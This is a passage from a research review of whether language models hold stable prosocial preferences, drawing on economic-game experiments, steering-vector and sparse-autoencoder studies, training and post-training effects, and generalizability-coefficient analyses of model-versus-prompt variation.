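When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and when β is large, the model nearly always picks the best one. For the games, the researchers also allowed for a model that ignores later rounds, gives them less weight, repeats its last move or sometimes chooses at random. They estimated these habits together with the preferences, because a low contribution could come from indifference to the partner or from a failure to think ahead.

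The two sets of estimates differed when the models had no persona prompt. In the tests, *a* was close to 0.5 for all three models, meaning that they gave about as much weight to the other person's money as to their own. In the games, *a* was close to 0 for every model in every dilemma. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, though by varying amounts.

The weight on equality was close to zero in both settings. This is compatible with the equal splits that many models choose in dictator games. If a is 0.5, every way of dividing a fixed sum has the same value, so even a very slight preference for equality produces an equal split.

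### One public-goods choice

A single round of the public goods game shows how much the difference matters. Suppose each player starts with 10 tokens, and each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The partner always contributes 5 tokens, and contributions don't affect the environment. These numbers are within the ranges that Abels and colleagues used.

| Model contributes | Model's payoff | Partner's payoff | Value if a = 0.5 | Value if a = 0 |
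|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 10 |

In the last two columns, all the weight is on money. Each token contributed costs the model 0.4 and gains the partner 0.8. The model should contribute all 10 tokens if we use the weight from the tests, and none if we use the weight from the games. The prediction switches at a = 1/3, which is far enough from both estimates that a small error in either wouldn't change the prediction.

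Abels and colleagues used the preferences estimated from the tests to predict what models would do in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The models' actual choices were closer to what a selfish player would choose, and in all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money and left their partner with little. Gemma chose less selfishly in that game, partly out of concern for the environment, according to the estimates.

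Partners did better in the other two dilemmas, but this doesn't show that the models cared about them. Suppose each player in the collective-risk dilemma starts with 10 tokens, the threshold is 10, the partner contributes 5, and missing the threshold carries a 90% chance of losing everything. A player who contributes nothing keeps 1 token on average, while one who contributes 5 keeps 5. A selfish player will therefore contribute, which also benefits its partner, so a researcher who only counted contributions would mistake it for a prosocial one.

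Gemma 4 31B also played the Centipede Game for Saponara and colleagues. A player with a = 0.5 would pass at every turn of the version with an equal ending, whatever it expected its partner to do, because passing always increases the total. Gemma took the pot at most turns, which fits the estimate from the dilemmas much better than the one from the tests. The comparison is rough because Gemma played this game with reasoning switched off.

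### Why the tests and games might disagree

Neither poor planning nor pessimism about the partner can explain the gap in the final round. Models may treat a division of points as a question about fairness and a game as a problem to solve. On this view, they are prosocial in one kind of task and selfish in another, and neither pattern is their true preference.

The description of the partner may also have mattered. The tests described a passive recipient, but the games described a partner that followed a stated rule. A model might reasonably give less weight to the earnings of a partner that always contributes 5 tokens, because it sounds like a computer program. Repeating the games with a partner described as a person, while still disclosing its moves, would help test this.

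Reasoning could also partly explain the models' selfishness in the games, since models often become less generous when they reason before choosing. Abels and colleagues state that the models took the tests with low reasoning effort, but they don't specify a setting for the games, where the models may have reasoned more.

Each game also had only one description. Changes in wording and layout can greatly affect cooperation, so another description might have produced a higher value of a. The three models are fairly small open ones, and larger models' preferences might carry over more faithfully from tests to games. Even so, the gap between the tests and the games is too large to ignore. A company that relied on the tests would expect an agent that gives the other side's interests as much weight as its own, but in these games the agent would hardly consider them.

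### Whether behaviour transfers between games

Abels and colleagues also report a more encouraging result from an experiment in which they gave each model 23 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about its own payoff or caring equally about everyone's payoff and the environment. They estimated a persona's preferences and habits from its choices in one dilemma, then used those estimates to predict its choices in another.

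The predictions were generally at least as accurate as a benchmark that assumed the model would follow its persona's instructions perfectly. Accuracy improved in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It fell modestly in a few other cases, such as when the researchers used Muse's choices in the common-pool dilemma to predict its contributions to the public good. The collective-risk dilemma was the best source of predictions for all three models, perhaps because its players can give up some of their own resources to prevent a shared loss.

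This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because it assumes that a model almost never departs from its best move. But the preferences estimated from different games also agreed with each other. Across personas, estimates from one game correlated with estimates from another about as strongly as the instructions did, and sometimes more strongly. Estimates from the tests generally correlated less strongly with those from the games, especially for the weights on money and the environment.

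For a, the share of weight on the partner's payoff, the tests predicted Gemma's and Qwen's estimated values in a game about as well as another game did. Averaged over all three models, a was 0.01 in the tests and 0.05 in the games for personas that ignored the partner's payoff, and 0.96 and 0.93 for personas that cared only about the partner's payoff. The tests can therefore agree with the games when a prompt tells the model what to care about, so the gap without a persona is unlikely to come from a basic flaw in the tests or the estimation method.

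However, the correlations mainly show that the models could tell these instructions apart and followed them in more than one setting. A model that obeys "care only about other people" in every game will behave consistently across games, and it will also be consistently selfish if told to be selfish. The sceptical view, that the prompt supplies the preferences, predicts the same correlations, so they do not show that the model has a consistent disposition of its own.

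The analyses of transfer left out the condition without a persona. The only evidence of consistency in that condition is that *a* was close to 0 in all three dilemmas for all three models. This consistent selfishness counts against the idea that unprompted preferences change completely with every game. But the models were too similar to show whether the most generous one in one game would also be the most generous in the next, and their weight on the environment differed between games. Abels and colleagues could use their existing data to test transfer without personas, by fitting each model's unprompted choices in one dilemma and predicting its unprompted choices in the other two.

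## Prosocial features inside models and the effect of training

Without a persona, the models that Abels and colleagues tested put almost no weight on their partner's payoff in any of the three dilemmas. Behaviour alone can't show whether one internal cause produced the choices in all three dilemmas or whether the models had learned a separate rule for each.

Researchers can investigate this in open models, where they can read a model's internal activity and steer the model by changing that activity while it runs. If one such change makes a model more generous in several games, the choices in those games share at least part of their cause.

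### Features that change how much Llama gives

Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave $46.40 on average in the dictator game and transferred $16.40 in the trust game. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they also looked for what inside the model produces these amounts.

Llama processes text in 32 layers. After each layer, it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, and the next layer works from that list. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many signals share them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed pattern of numbers that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the idea of splitting equally. Together, the dictionaries for all 32 layers contain about 8.4 million features.

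The researchers searched for the relevant features in three steps.

1. They gave Llama two dictator-game prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish", which led to average gifts of 49.1% and 22.1%.
2. They measured how much each feature contributed to the difference in internal activity between the two prompts.
3. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts, which changed the sum of money, the wording or the adjectives. They kept only features that pointed the same way in all nine pairs, and chose the 2,048 with the strongest link to the difference.

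These features might have been by-products of the decision, so the researchers tested them with activation patching. They ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Since nothing else changed, a smaller gift would show that those features help determine how much the model gives.

Overwriting 328 features that were relatively active on reasoning problems lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two personas. Overwriting a random set of the other candidate features lowered it by 0.6 points. Features linked to words such as "zero", "split" and "equal" had a large effect, while those linked to emotional words such as "sad" and "fun" had little effect.

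Patching needs a second prompt to copy from. A steering vector does not. The researchers added up the differences between the generous and selfish values of 655 features to get one vector for each layer, and applied it while the model answered a prompt with no persona:

new activity = old activity + α × steering vector

Setting α to 1 moves the model's activity in the generous direction, and setting it to −1 moves it in the selfish direction. The vector came entirely from the dictator game, but it also changed transfers in the trust game. The average rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected directions.

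### What the vector might represent

In all these games, the more generous answer was also the larger number, so the vector might just make Llama write larger numbers. As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three puzzles that have numerical answers but involve no sharing. One is to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The vector hardly changed Llama's answers to these puzzles.

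This makes a general push towards larger numbers less likely, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. The model may strongly favour a puzzle's correct answer, while a gift can be any amount. All nine pairs of prompts asked for the other player's amount. A stronger check would ask how much the model would keep, so that a generous answer would be a smaller number.

Results from the ultimatum game also suggest that the vector represents something other than w, the weight on the other person's payoff. In this game, the responder states the smallest offer it will accept. A responder with any positive w should accept every offer, because refusing leaves both players with nothing. But adding the vector made Llama demand a larger share, which fits a norm of fair division better than concern for the other player.

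The size of the trust-game transfer suggests the same thing. If the partner returns nothing, a transfer of $25 leaves both the model and the partner with $75. A player with w above one-third should send the whole $100. Llama's average transfer of $43.20 is closer to $50 than to either amount, which we would expect if the vector mainly made an even split of the original sum more attractive. This is only suggestive, though, because an average can hide a mix of small and large transfers.

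Whatever the vector represents, Llama seems to use some of the same internal processing in several games, which counts against the idea that it follows a completely separate rule in each. But its default generosity still varied widely, from 46.4% given in one game without steering to 16.4% in the other. A model could therefore have a general representation of generosity and still have a default that depends on the situation.

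### Raising and lowering altruism

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a similar effect in Qwen 2.5-7B without using an autoencoder. They gave the model instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest, then collected its answers to 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. To get an altruism vector, they subtracted the model's average internal activity for the self-interested answers from its average for the altruistic ones.

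Adding this vector raised the average dictator gift from $15 to as much as $55. In one respect, this is better evidence of a general representation than the Llama result, because the vector came from ordinary moral questions instead of another economic game. The largest average gift was also more than half the money, so a tendency to split the money equally can't fully explain the increase.

Subtracting the vector worked much less well. Gifts fell slightly at first, but stronger steering in the selfish direction made them rise again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line inside the model. The starting gift of $15 also left little room for a decrease, but Llama's trust-game transfer started at about the same level, and negative steering reduced it to 2.8%. The Llama vector may have captured selfishness better because it came from selfish choices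 in a game.

Steering sometimes changed what the model wrote more than what it did. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could offer compensation, strong steering tripled its altruism rating from an AI judge but increased the payment by only 50%. In trust games where the partner had betrayed the model, steering with a separate forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but it sent less money. A judge that reads only a model's explanations could therefore seriously overestimate the effect of steering on its behavior.

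The researchers also measured the unsteered model's activity along the altruism vector. Altruistic instructions moved the activity further along the vector, and its position varied between games. With no instruction, the activity was about where selfish instructions put it. Llama, by contrast, gave by default about as much as it did when playing a generous character. The two models appear to represent altruism in similar ways but have very different defaults, although the prompts also differed.

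Another vector, built from the model's expectations of other agents, changed its predictions of their generosity more than the altruism vector did. The model's beliefs about a partner thus seem partly separate from its willingness to give. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure Llama's expectations, so it could have transferred more in the trust game partly because it expected the partner to return more.

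Steering can also be easier to adjust than a persona prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) found that in lottery choices, small changes in wording had large, unpredictable effects, while increasing the steering strength changed behaviour more smoothly. The pattern was similar in ultimatum games.

### A direction that depends on two words

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports a direction in Llama-3-8B that controls the model's choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Adjusting its strength at a single layer moved the probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%. A direction can have this much control over one game without representing a general prosocial disposition.

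Pushing Llama in the direction that increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made it cooperate less in the stag hunt. In that game, two players do best if both choose "stag", but "hare" is safer for a player who doubts the other, and Llama chose hare more often. The direction had little effect in two other games, though the model's choices shifted somewhat in one of them at strengths that made its text incoherent.

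The internal signal for cooperation also depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and disappeared when the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square". Three larger models cooperated in every round with the original words but only 36% to 52% of the time with the new ones. The payoffs were the same, so a stable weight on the partner's payoff can't explain the drop.

Vocabulary doesn't explain all cooperation by models, since the top Claude models still cooperated in about 70% of rounds when Affonso used neutral letters for the actions. But the Llama result shows the risk of deriving a steering vector from one game with familiar labels. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their extraction on new prompts, they got a direction almost perpendicular to the original, and adjusting its strength never raised the probability of cooperation above 51%.

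Random directions are a useful comparison because a large enough disturbance can change a model's output whatever the direction represents. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) added a preference vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from those describing another. Flipping the vector's sign moved a Gemma model's probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect. The model chose between tasks rather than payoffs for other people, but the same comparison would strengthen a study of altruism.

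### Assigned SVO profiles

If models represent different degrees of prosociality internally, they should be able to act as prosocially as a prompt tells them to. GPT-3.5 could already do this crudely. Phelps and Russell found that it gave nothing in the dictator game when playing a selfish or competitive character, but it didn't give significantly more as an altruistic character than as a cooperative one.

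Saponara and colleagues ran a more detailed test in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. They took 56 profiles from people who had completed the Slider Measure and gave each one to eight models before the Centipede Game. The prompt listed the person's six choices, the resulting SVO angle and its category, and told the model to act accordingly. They then weighted each profile by how common it was among those people.

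Models with more prosocial profiles generally passed more often and so stopped the game later. But in the version where passing on the last turn leaves both players with nothing, prosocial profiles made models slightly more likely to take the pot on that turn. This suggests that the models weren't simply associating the word "prosocial" with passing.

Assigning profiles to the models also brought their choices closer to those of human players. The table shows the average gap between the models' probability of taking the pot and the rate at which humans took it.

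| Version of the game | No profile | With profiles | Average reduction across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything at the end | 0.32 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Equal split at the end | 0.46 | 0.28 | 36% |

The best results had a gap of about 0.1, but many models still fitted poorly. In the version that ends with nothing, a player who tossed a coin at every turn matched people better than all but two of the models. Part of the improvement may also come from variety, because the models' default choices were far more uniform than people's, and the 56 profiles made them more varied.

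Saponara and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for simulating people without having stable social preferences of its own, because it only needs to predict how someone with a given profile would act. The models' own social value orientation (SVO) angles changed with the prompt and the order of the options, but the models could still make choices that fit an assigned profile.

This also limits what the steering studies show. The Llama vector is the difference between a generous character and a selfish one, so adding it is like assigning a persona without words. The vector works in several games, which shows that Llama can keep a character from one game to the next, much as the personas in Abels and colleagues' study kept similar inferred preferences across games. But this doesn't show which character Llama plays when nobody assigns one.

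### Training on descriptions of users

Training could give a model a more lasting default because it changes the model itself, which can affect its answers to every later prompt. The October 2026 study *Social Priors*, by Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, tested this by training copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers, forum discussions and similar documents.

The researchers started from 1,625 realistic uses of AI, such as a researcher surveying a field. For each planned document, another model wrote four versions, which differed in whether users mostly wanted to help others, exploit others, advance their own legitimate goals or just finish a task. The researchers trained each copy of Qwen on one set of about 12,000 documents. The "prosocial" model was trained on the documents about helpful users and the "antisocial" model on those about exploitative users, but neither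 was trained directly to share or to be selfish.

The models then played a trust game in which they could send a partner up to $10. The table shows how much the two kinds of model sent after seeing ten of the partner's past exchanges.

| Partner and record | Prosocial Qwen | Antisocial Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Person who returned money | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI user who returned money | $8.60 | $3.70 |
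| Random device that returned money | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person who returned little | $4.30 | $0.10 |
| Random device that returned little | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The antisocial models showed distrust of people, particularly the AI users that their documents described, but not of devices. After a bad record, they sent more money to a device than the prosocial models did. A single weight on the partner's payoff can't explain this pattern, especially since the money a device kept still went to another participant. The training seems to have changed the models' expectations of people or their norms for treating them, depending on whether a person or a device controlled the return.

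Comparing the trained models with the original Qwen makes the labels even harder to interpret. With no record, the original sent an unfamiliar person $1.54, the antisocial version sent $3.47, and the prosocial version sent more still. Training on these documents made Qwen send more to strangers even when the documents described users as exploitative, perhaps because this kind of training has side effects unrelated to what the documents say.

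The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B. The prosocial version again sent an unfamiliar person more than the antisocial version did ($3.40 and $1.10), but this time the original model was in between, at $2.30. OLMo didn't show Qwen's reversal for devices. After a bad record, prosocial OLMo sent a device $6.50 and antisocial OLMo sent $3.50. The broad difference between the prosocial and antisocial versions therefore appeared in both models, but how it depended on the partner varied between them.

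Expectations don't fully explain the transfers either. Prosocial OLMo sent about three times as much as antisocial OLMo, even though it expected a slightly smaller return from sending the full $10 ($12.60 versus $13.20). Even a purely selfish player should send the full $10 if it expects more than that back and doesn't mind the risk. Both versions sent far less, so their stated expectations may be a poor guide to their decisions.

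Another experiment had five copies of a model share a lake, where taking too many fish would stop the stock from recovering.

| Group | Qwen groups that lasted 12 months | OLMo groups that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial models | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Four originals and one prosocial model | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
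| Four originals and one antisocial model | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

One antisocial model was enough to make every group fail. But the prosocial models also did worse than the originals, so training on text about helpful users didn't make either model better at preserving a shared resource. The Qwen models sometimes failed to follow the simulation's format, even after extra training to reduce such errors, so some of the damage may reflect lost competence instead of selfishness.

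The researchers also found that the internal difference between the prosocial and antisocial versions of the trained Qwen models corresponded to a range of characters, with ones such as "caregiver" and "altruist" at one end and "saboteur" at the other. But steering along a combined persona direction changed trust-game transfers by at most $0.09, while the gap between the two versions was $1.66. A direction can therefore describe a difference that training produced without being the cause of that difference.

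### Before and after post-training

The *Social Priors* experiments show that training can change how much a model gives, but they don't show whether ordinary post-training makes chatbots generous. Differences between companies' models suggest that training matters, but the companies also use different data and model designs. Comparing the same model before and after post-training is a better test.

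*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), an early study, found signs that post-training increases fairness. Among GPT models trained to follow instructions, larger ones recommended more equal divisions in a dictator game. GPT models without that training didn't show the same trend, and the paper interprets this as a sign that instruction training was crucial. These models are now very old, and what a model recommends may differ from what it would choose itself.

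Some prosocial behaviour may already be present in the pretrained model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the internal push towards cooperation in the pretrained version of Llama-3-8B as well, and conclude that instruction training adjusts it rather than creating it. This is plausible because the text that models learn from often describes people cooperating.

In the *COOPSHIFT* experiments by Liu and colleagues, post-trained models cooperated less in repeated games than their pretrained versions did. The table shows the average cooperation rate at each stage of training when the models could see the last 40 rounds.

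| Game | Pretrained | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Taking less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |

The last game is the closest to a test of SVO. At its most favourable setting, each point a player gave up produced 2.4 points for the other two players combined, so a player with w above 0.42 should give up points even if nobody reciprocates. The post-trained versions rarely did. But they may have been responding to partners who had stopped giving up points, and the pretrained versions may have been choosing almost at random. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that training replaced concern for others with selfishness.

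The effect of further training also depended on whether the game was repeated. In one-shot public goods games, versions trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 percentage points more on average than versions trained only on example answers, but in repeated games they contributed 0.8 points less. A researcher who tested only one-shot games would conclude that this training made models more cooperative and miss that it had almost no effect in repeated play.

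Post-training also makes models worse at predicting people's choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained Qwen, OLMo and Llama models on a large collection of psychology experiments, including economic games. The post-trained versions did worse across model families, sizes and training methods. This result doesn't show whether post-training made the models more or less generous, since a model that always split equally would also predict people's varied choices badly.

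Different stages of post-training can have opposite effects on a model's cooperation. Liu and colleagues tracked Nemotron-Cascade-8B through seven stages. A stage that rewarded following instructions raised its cooperation in both one-shot and repeated games, after an earlier stage had trained it on human preferences. To test directly where a chatbot's generosity comes from, researchers could give the model the same one-shot division task after every stage. They would use several wordings and put the options in both orders, to distinguish changes in generosity from changes in how well the model understands the question.

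## Separating the model's share from the prompt's share

Training and the prompt can both change how much a model gives. To find out how much of the variation comes from each, researchers need to test several models on the same task in several contexts.

Suppose three models each have $100 to divide, and all three give less when they bargain for a client than when they share with a stranger, but their ranking from most to least generous stays the same.

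| Model | Sharing with a stranger | Paying into a group fund | Bargaining for a client | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $40 | $30 | $40 |
| B | $40 | $30 | $20 | $30 |
| C | $30 | $20 | $10 | $20 |

Half of the variation in giving is between models and half is between contexts. No model gives a fixed amount across contexts, but any one context is enough to identify the most generous model.

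Now suppose that the models swap places instead.

| Model | Sharing with a stranger | Paying into a group fund | Bargaining for a client | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $30 | $10 | $30 |
| B | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| C | $10 | $30 | $50 | $30 |

All three models average $30, and so do all three contexts, so neither the model nor the context alone is enough to predict a gift. All the variation is model-by-context interaction, meaning that the models react differently to the same change of context.

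Averages over models can hide this kind of variation. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared two ways of ending the prompt in cooperation games, "Now make your decision" and "Please make your decision now". The average difference was only 0.007 on a measure of how close the players came to the best joint result, and the study used one wording from then on. Such a small rewording probably had little effect on any model, but we can't conclude that from the average alone. When the invented models swap places, the average effect of context is zero, even though A's gift falls by $40 and C's rises by $40.

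### The generalizability coefficient

Psychologists use a generalizability coefficient to estimate how well a ranking would hold up in new contexts:

G = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / contexts + error variance / (contexts × repeats))

Model variance measures how much the models' overall averages differ. Interaction variance measures how far models depart from those averages in particular contexts, after subtracting any shift that all the models share. Error variance is the variation between repeats of the same prompt. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a new set of contexts would separate the models in much the same way.

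The table shows the coefficient when the model variance is 100, the interaction variance is 100 and the error variance is 50.

| Contexts | Repeats in each | Answers per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.97 |

Repeating a context reduces only the error term. With one context, the interaction term stays at 100, so the coefficient cannot exceed 100 / 200. Testing two contexts once each gives a higher coefficient than testing one context a thousand times.

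This is why repeating one prompt many times can't establish a disposition. Model A gives a stranger $50 in both invented examples. A thousand repeats would measure that amount very precisely, but they couldn't show whether A is the most generous model in general or only with strangers.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model that graded answers gave identical scores on two runs, so its reliability coefficient was a perfect 1.000. The paper points out that the coefficient would have been the same however bad the grades were. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

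The formula leaves out shifts that all models share, because they don't affect the ranking. A researcher who wants to report a typical amount has to add the context variance, divided by the number of contexts, to the formula's denominator. When the invented models keep their order, one context gives a coefficient of 1 for the ranking but only 0.5 for the amounts.

Averaging also makes sense only over interchangeable contexts. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes that researchers decide which conditions to average over before they see the data. They should average over a condition, such as wording or option order, if their claim doesn't mention it and any version would do equally well. If the claim names the condition, as in "gives $20 when bargaining", they should report results for that condition separately.

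The paper recommends reporting results separately when in doubt, because pooling them can hide reversals. It found 16 cases in which the better model changed with the number of solved examples in the prompt. Pooling would have produced a single winner in 15 of them.

### How published studies divide the variation

The most relevant figures come from Han and colleagues, who varied the payoff scale and the language in prisoner's dilemmas. They divided the variation in five models' cooperation rates as follows.

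| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Model by payoff scale | 17.9% |
| Model by language | 17.0% |
| Payoff scale | 5.8% |
| Language by payoff scale | 3.6% |
| Language | 1.5% |
| Everything else | 8.7% |

These results imply a coefficient of about 0.44 for a cooperation rate measured in one language at one payoff scale, and about 0.87 for an average over all 50 combinations. Han and colleagues conclude that cooperation should not be treated as a fixed model trait. That conclusion is right for a rate from a single condition, but the averages distinguish these five models fairly well.

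It's less clear that the averages measure concern for others. Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time when told that it was cooperative and 80% of the time when told that it was selfish. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation. Han and colleagues suggest that some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators instead of the partner in crime. Part of the model's 45% share may therefore come from differences in how models interpret the word "cooperative".

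Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found that the model accounted for a much smaller share of measured preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, human oversight and repetitive work. The questions came in five formats, including forced choices and direct requests for an exchange rate, and each was asked five times. Hung excluded three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, from the main analysis because they gave too many unusable answers.

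Hung measured how each model ranked the outcomes and found that 87.6% of the variation between models' rankings depended on the question format. The same method gave an average of 27.8% in simulated data with no format effect, so noise doesn't explain the result. The coefficient was 0.05 for one format asked once and 0.35 for the full design. Doubling the repeats in the full design would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. With a single format, unlimited repeats would raise it to only about 0.12.

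Adding a new question format helps only if it differs substantially from the existing ones. Models' forced choices between outcomes and their predictions of those choices produced almost the same ranking of outcomes (a correlation of 0.99). The forced choices had almost no correlation (0.01) with models' answers when asked for the highest numerical cost they would accept to earn points. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, since choosing between two outcomes and setting a limit on a cost are different tasks.

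A low coefficient can also mean that the models are alike. If every model gave about $50 in every context, the model variance would be close to zero and so would the coefficient, even though each model was steady. The rankings of Hung's five remaining models correlated at between 0.62 and 0.95, so similarity between the models probably explains part of the low figure. The coefficient shows whether a test can distinguish between models, so researchers have to check separately whether each model's level stays steady across contexts.

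The model's share can also vary from one topic to another. Hung's coefficient was 0.89 for attitudes to human oversight but zero for attitudes to deleting a model's weights. Models could likewise differ consistently in how they treat strangers but not in how they bargain.

Trhlik and colleagues used software to score 11 traits in nine models' writing, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the model and how much from the writing task. On average, the model accounted for 40%, the task for 40%, and the interaction between them for 20%. For agreeableness, the trait closest to prosociality, the model's share was 65%. These differences between models were fairly consistent but too small to matter much, because agreeableness scores varied by less than one percentage point across all the models and tasks.

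Didenko and colleagues' results look more like those of the invented models that keep their order. They gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible choices that reflected different cultural values. Models chose the more secular or emancipative option about 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The models' rankings in different roles still agreed more than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but some models in the middle of the ranking moved by more than ten places.

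This stable ranking could still be an artefact of the order of the options. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically, and they never reversed the order in the main experiment. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score highly in every role. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but the surviving records don't include the size of the effect.

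These coefficients are uncertain when a study includes few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks, using four kinds of surrounding software. Its coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the benchmarks might rank models very well or not at all. The analyses by Han and colleagues and by Hung also use five models, so their coefficients are rough estimates.

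### Lessons from the debate about human traits

A large interaction between model and prompt could be taken as evidence that models have no dispositions. The psychologist Walter Mischel similarly argued in 1968 that people's behaviour changes so much between situations that broad traits predict it poorly. Some philosophers later applied this argument to moral character. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes some of their evidence, such as an experiment in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful. Critics either dispute such experiments or argue that a character trait can include sensitivity to situations.

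One reply to Mischel is that traits predict average behaviour much better than single acts. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that stable differences between people typically account for only 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express the Big Five traits from moment to moment. Under the formula above, an average over ten independent moments would have a coefficient of 0.71 to 0.87. So a person's behaviour at one moment can be a poor guide to a trait that is clear over a week.

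The 0.44 implied by Han and colleagues' results is slightly above the human range, but the comparison is less favourable to models than it looks. The human figures come from moments that differ in company, mood and purpose, while the models played the same game with different numbers and languages. Much of the models' variation came from changes that should not have mattered.

Another reply is that the variation itself can have a stable pattern. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that people have characteristic responses to particular situations, which psychologists often write as "if-then" rules. This is the human version of a context-dependent profile. *Personas Are Not People* includes such a response, specific to one person in one context, as a term in its formula for behaviour.

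Models A and C could have such patterns in the example where they swap places. The pattern counts as error in the coefficient because it doesn't increase the difference between the models' averages. A researcher could test whether it is a real profile by rewriting all three contexts with different wording, amounts and option order. If A again gave about $50, $30 and $10, it would have a context-dependent profile. If it gave $20, $45 and $25, the original pattern was probably an artefact of the prompts.

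*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports a possible sign of if-then patterns inside models. Questions about the same topic produced similar internal activity, which formed a distinct cluster for each of four topics. However, the method selects the combinations of signals that best separate the topics, and questions on one topic also share vocabulary. The clusters don't show that a model behaves consistently within a topic.

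### Where models differ from people

These replies show that variation alone doesn't rule out a disposition. But when Abels and colleagues gave models different personas, the weight the models put on a partner's payoff varied across almost its whole range. No one-sentence request could change a person's values that much.

A model can play a selfish character without its default disposition changing, so a test of that disposition should vary the task and leave the persona alone. Trhlik and colleagues varied the writing task partly because doing so doesn't change whom the model is asked to act as. The results of such a test may not apply when a company's system prompt assigns the model another character.

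Models are also less independent of one another than human participants are. Models from one company tend to behave alike, and some apparently different models may be the same. Didenko and colleagues found that Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers in all 214 scenarios where both had usable results, so their 20 product names covered 19 models. Affonso's study of 25 models counts Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice each, once with reasoning and once without.

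Related models can also react to a prompt in the same way. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied probes, which read a property from a model's internal activity. In an analysis of seven models, the text around a question raised some model families' scores relative to others', and this effect accounted for 9.3% of the variation in scores. Testing more models from the same families would therefore add less information than testing unrelated models, and treating them all as independent would make a coefficient look too precise.

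### Does the disposition belong to the character or the network?

Ajayi and colleagues describe two opposing views of language models. One is that a model is a collection of possible characters with no stable identity, and the other is that it has stable values that emerge as models become larger. The persona selection account of Marks and colleagues suggests a position between them, in which any prosocial disposition would belong to the Assistant, the model's default character, and a selfish persona would not be evidence against it.

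If the character view is right, training the same network to play a different default character should change its preferences. Hung compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3, which has the same pretrained network but different post-training. Their rankings of the 15 outcomes hardly correlated (0.05), while Llama's correlated at 0.57 to 0.60 with those of three unrelated models. This is only weak support for the view, because Hermes gave usable answers to just 37% of the questions and its ranking was too noisy to correlate strongly with any model's.

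One result that would count against the character view is a steady preference in a pretrained network that has not yet learned to play the Assistant. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a push towards cooperation in pretrained Llama-3-8B, but it depended on the names of the actions, so it isn't good evidence of concern for others.

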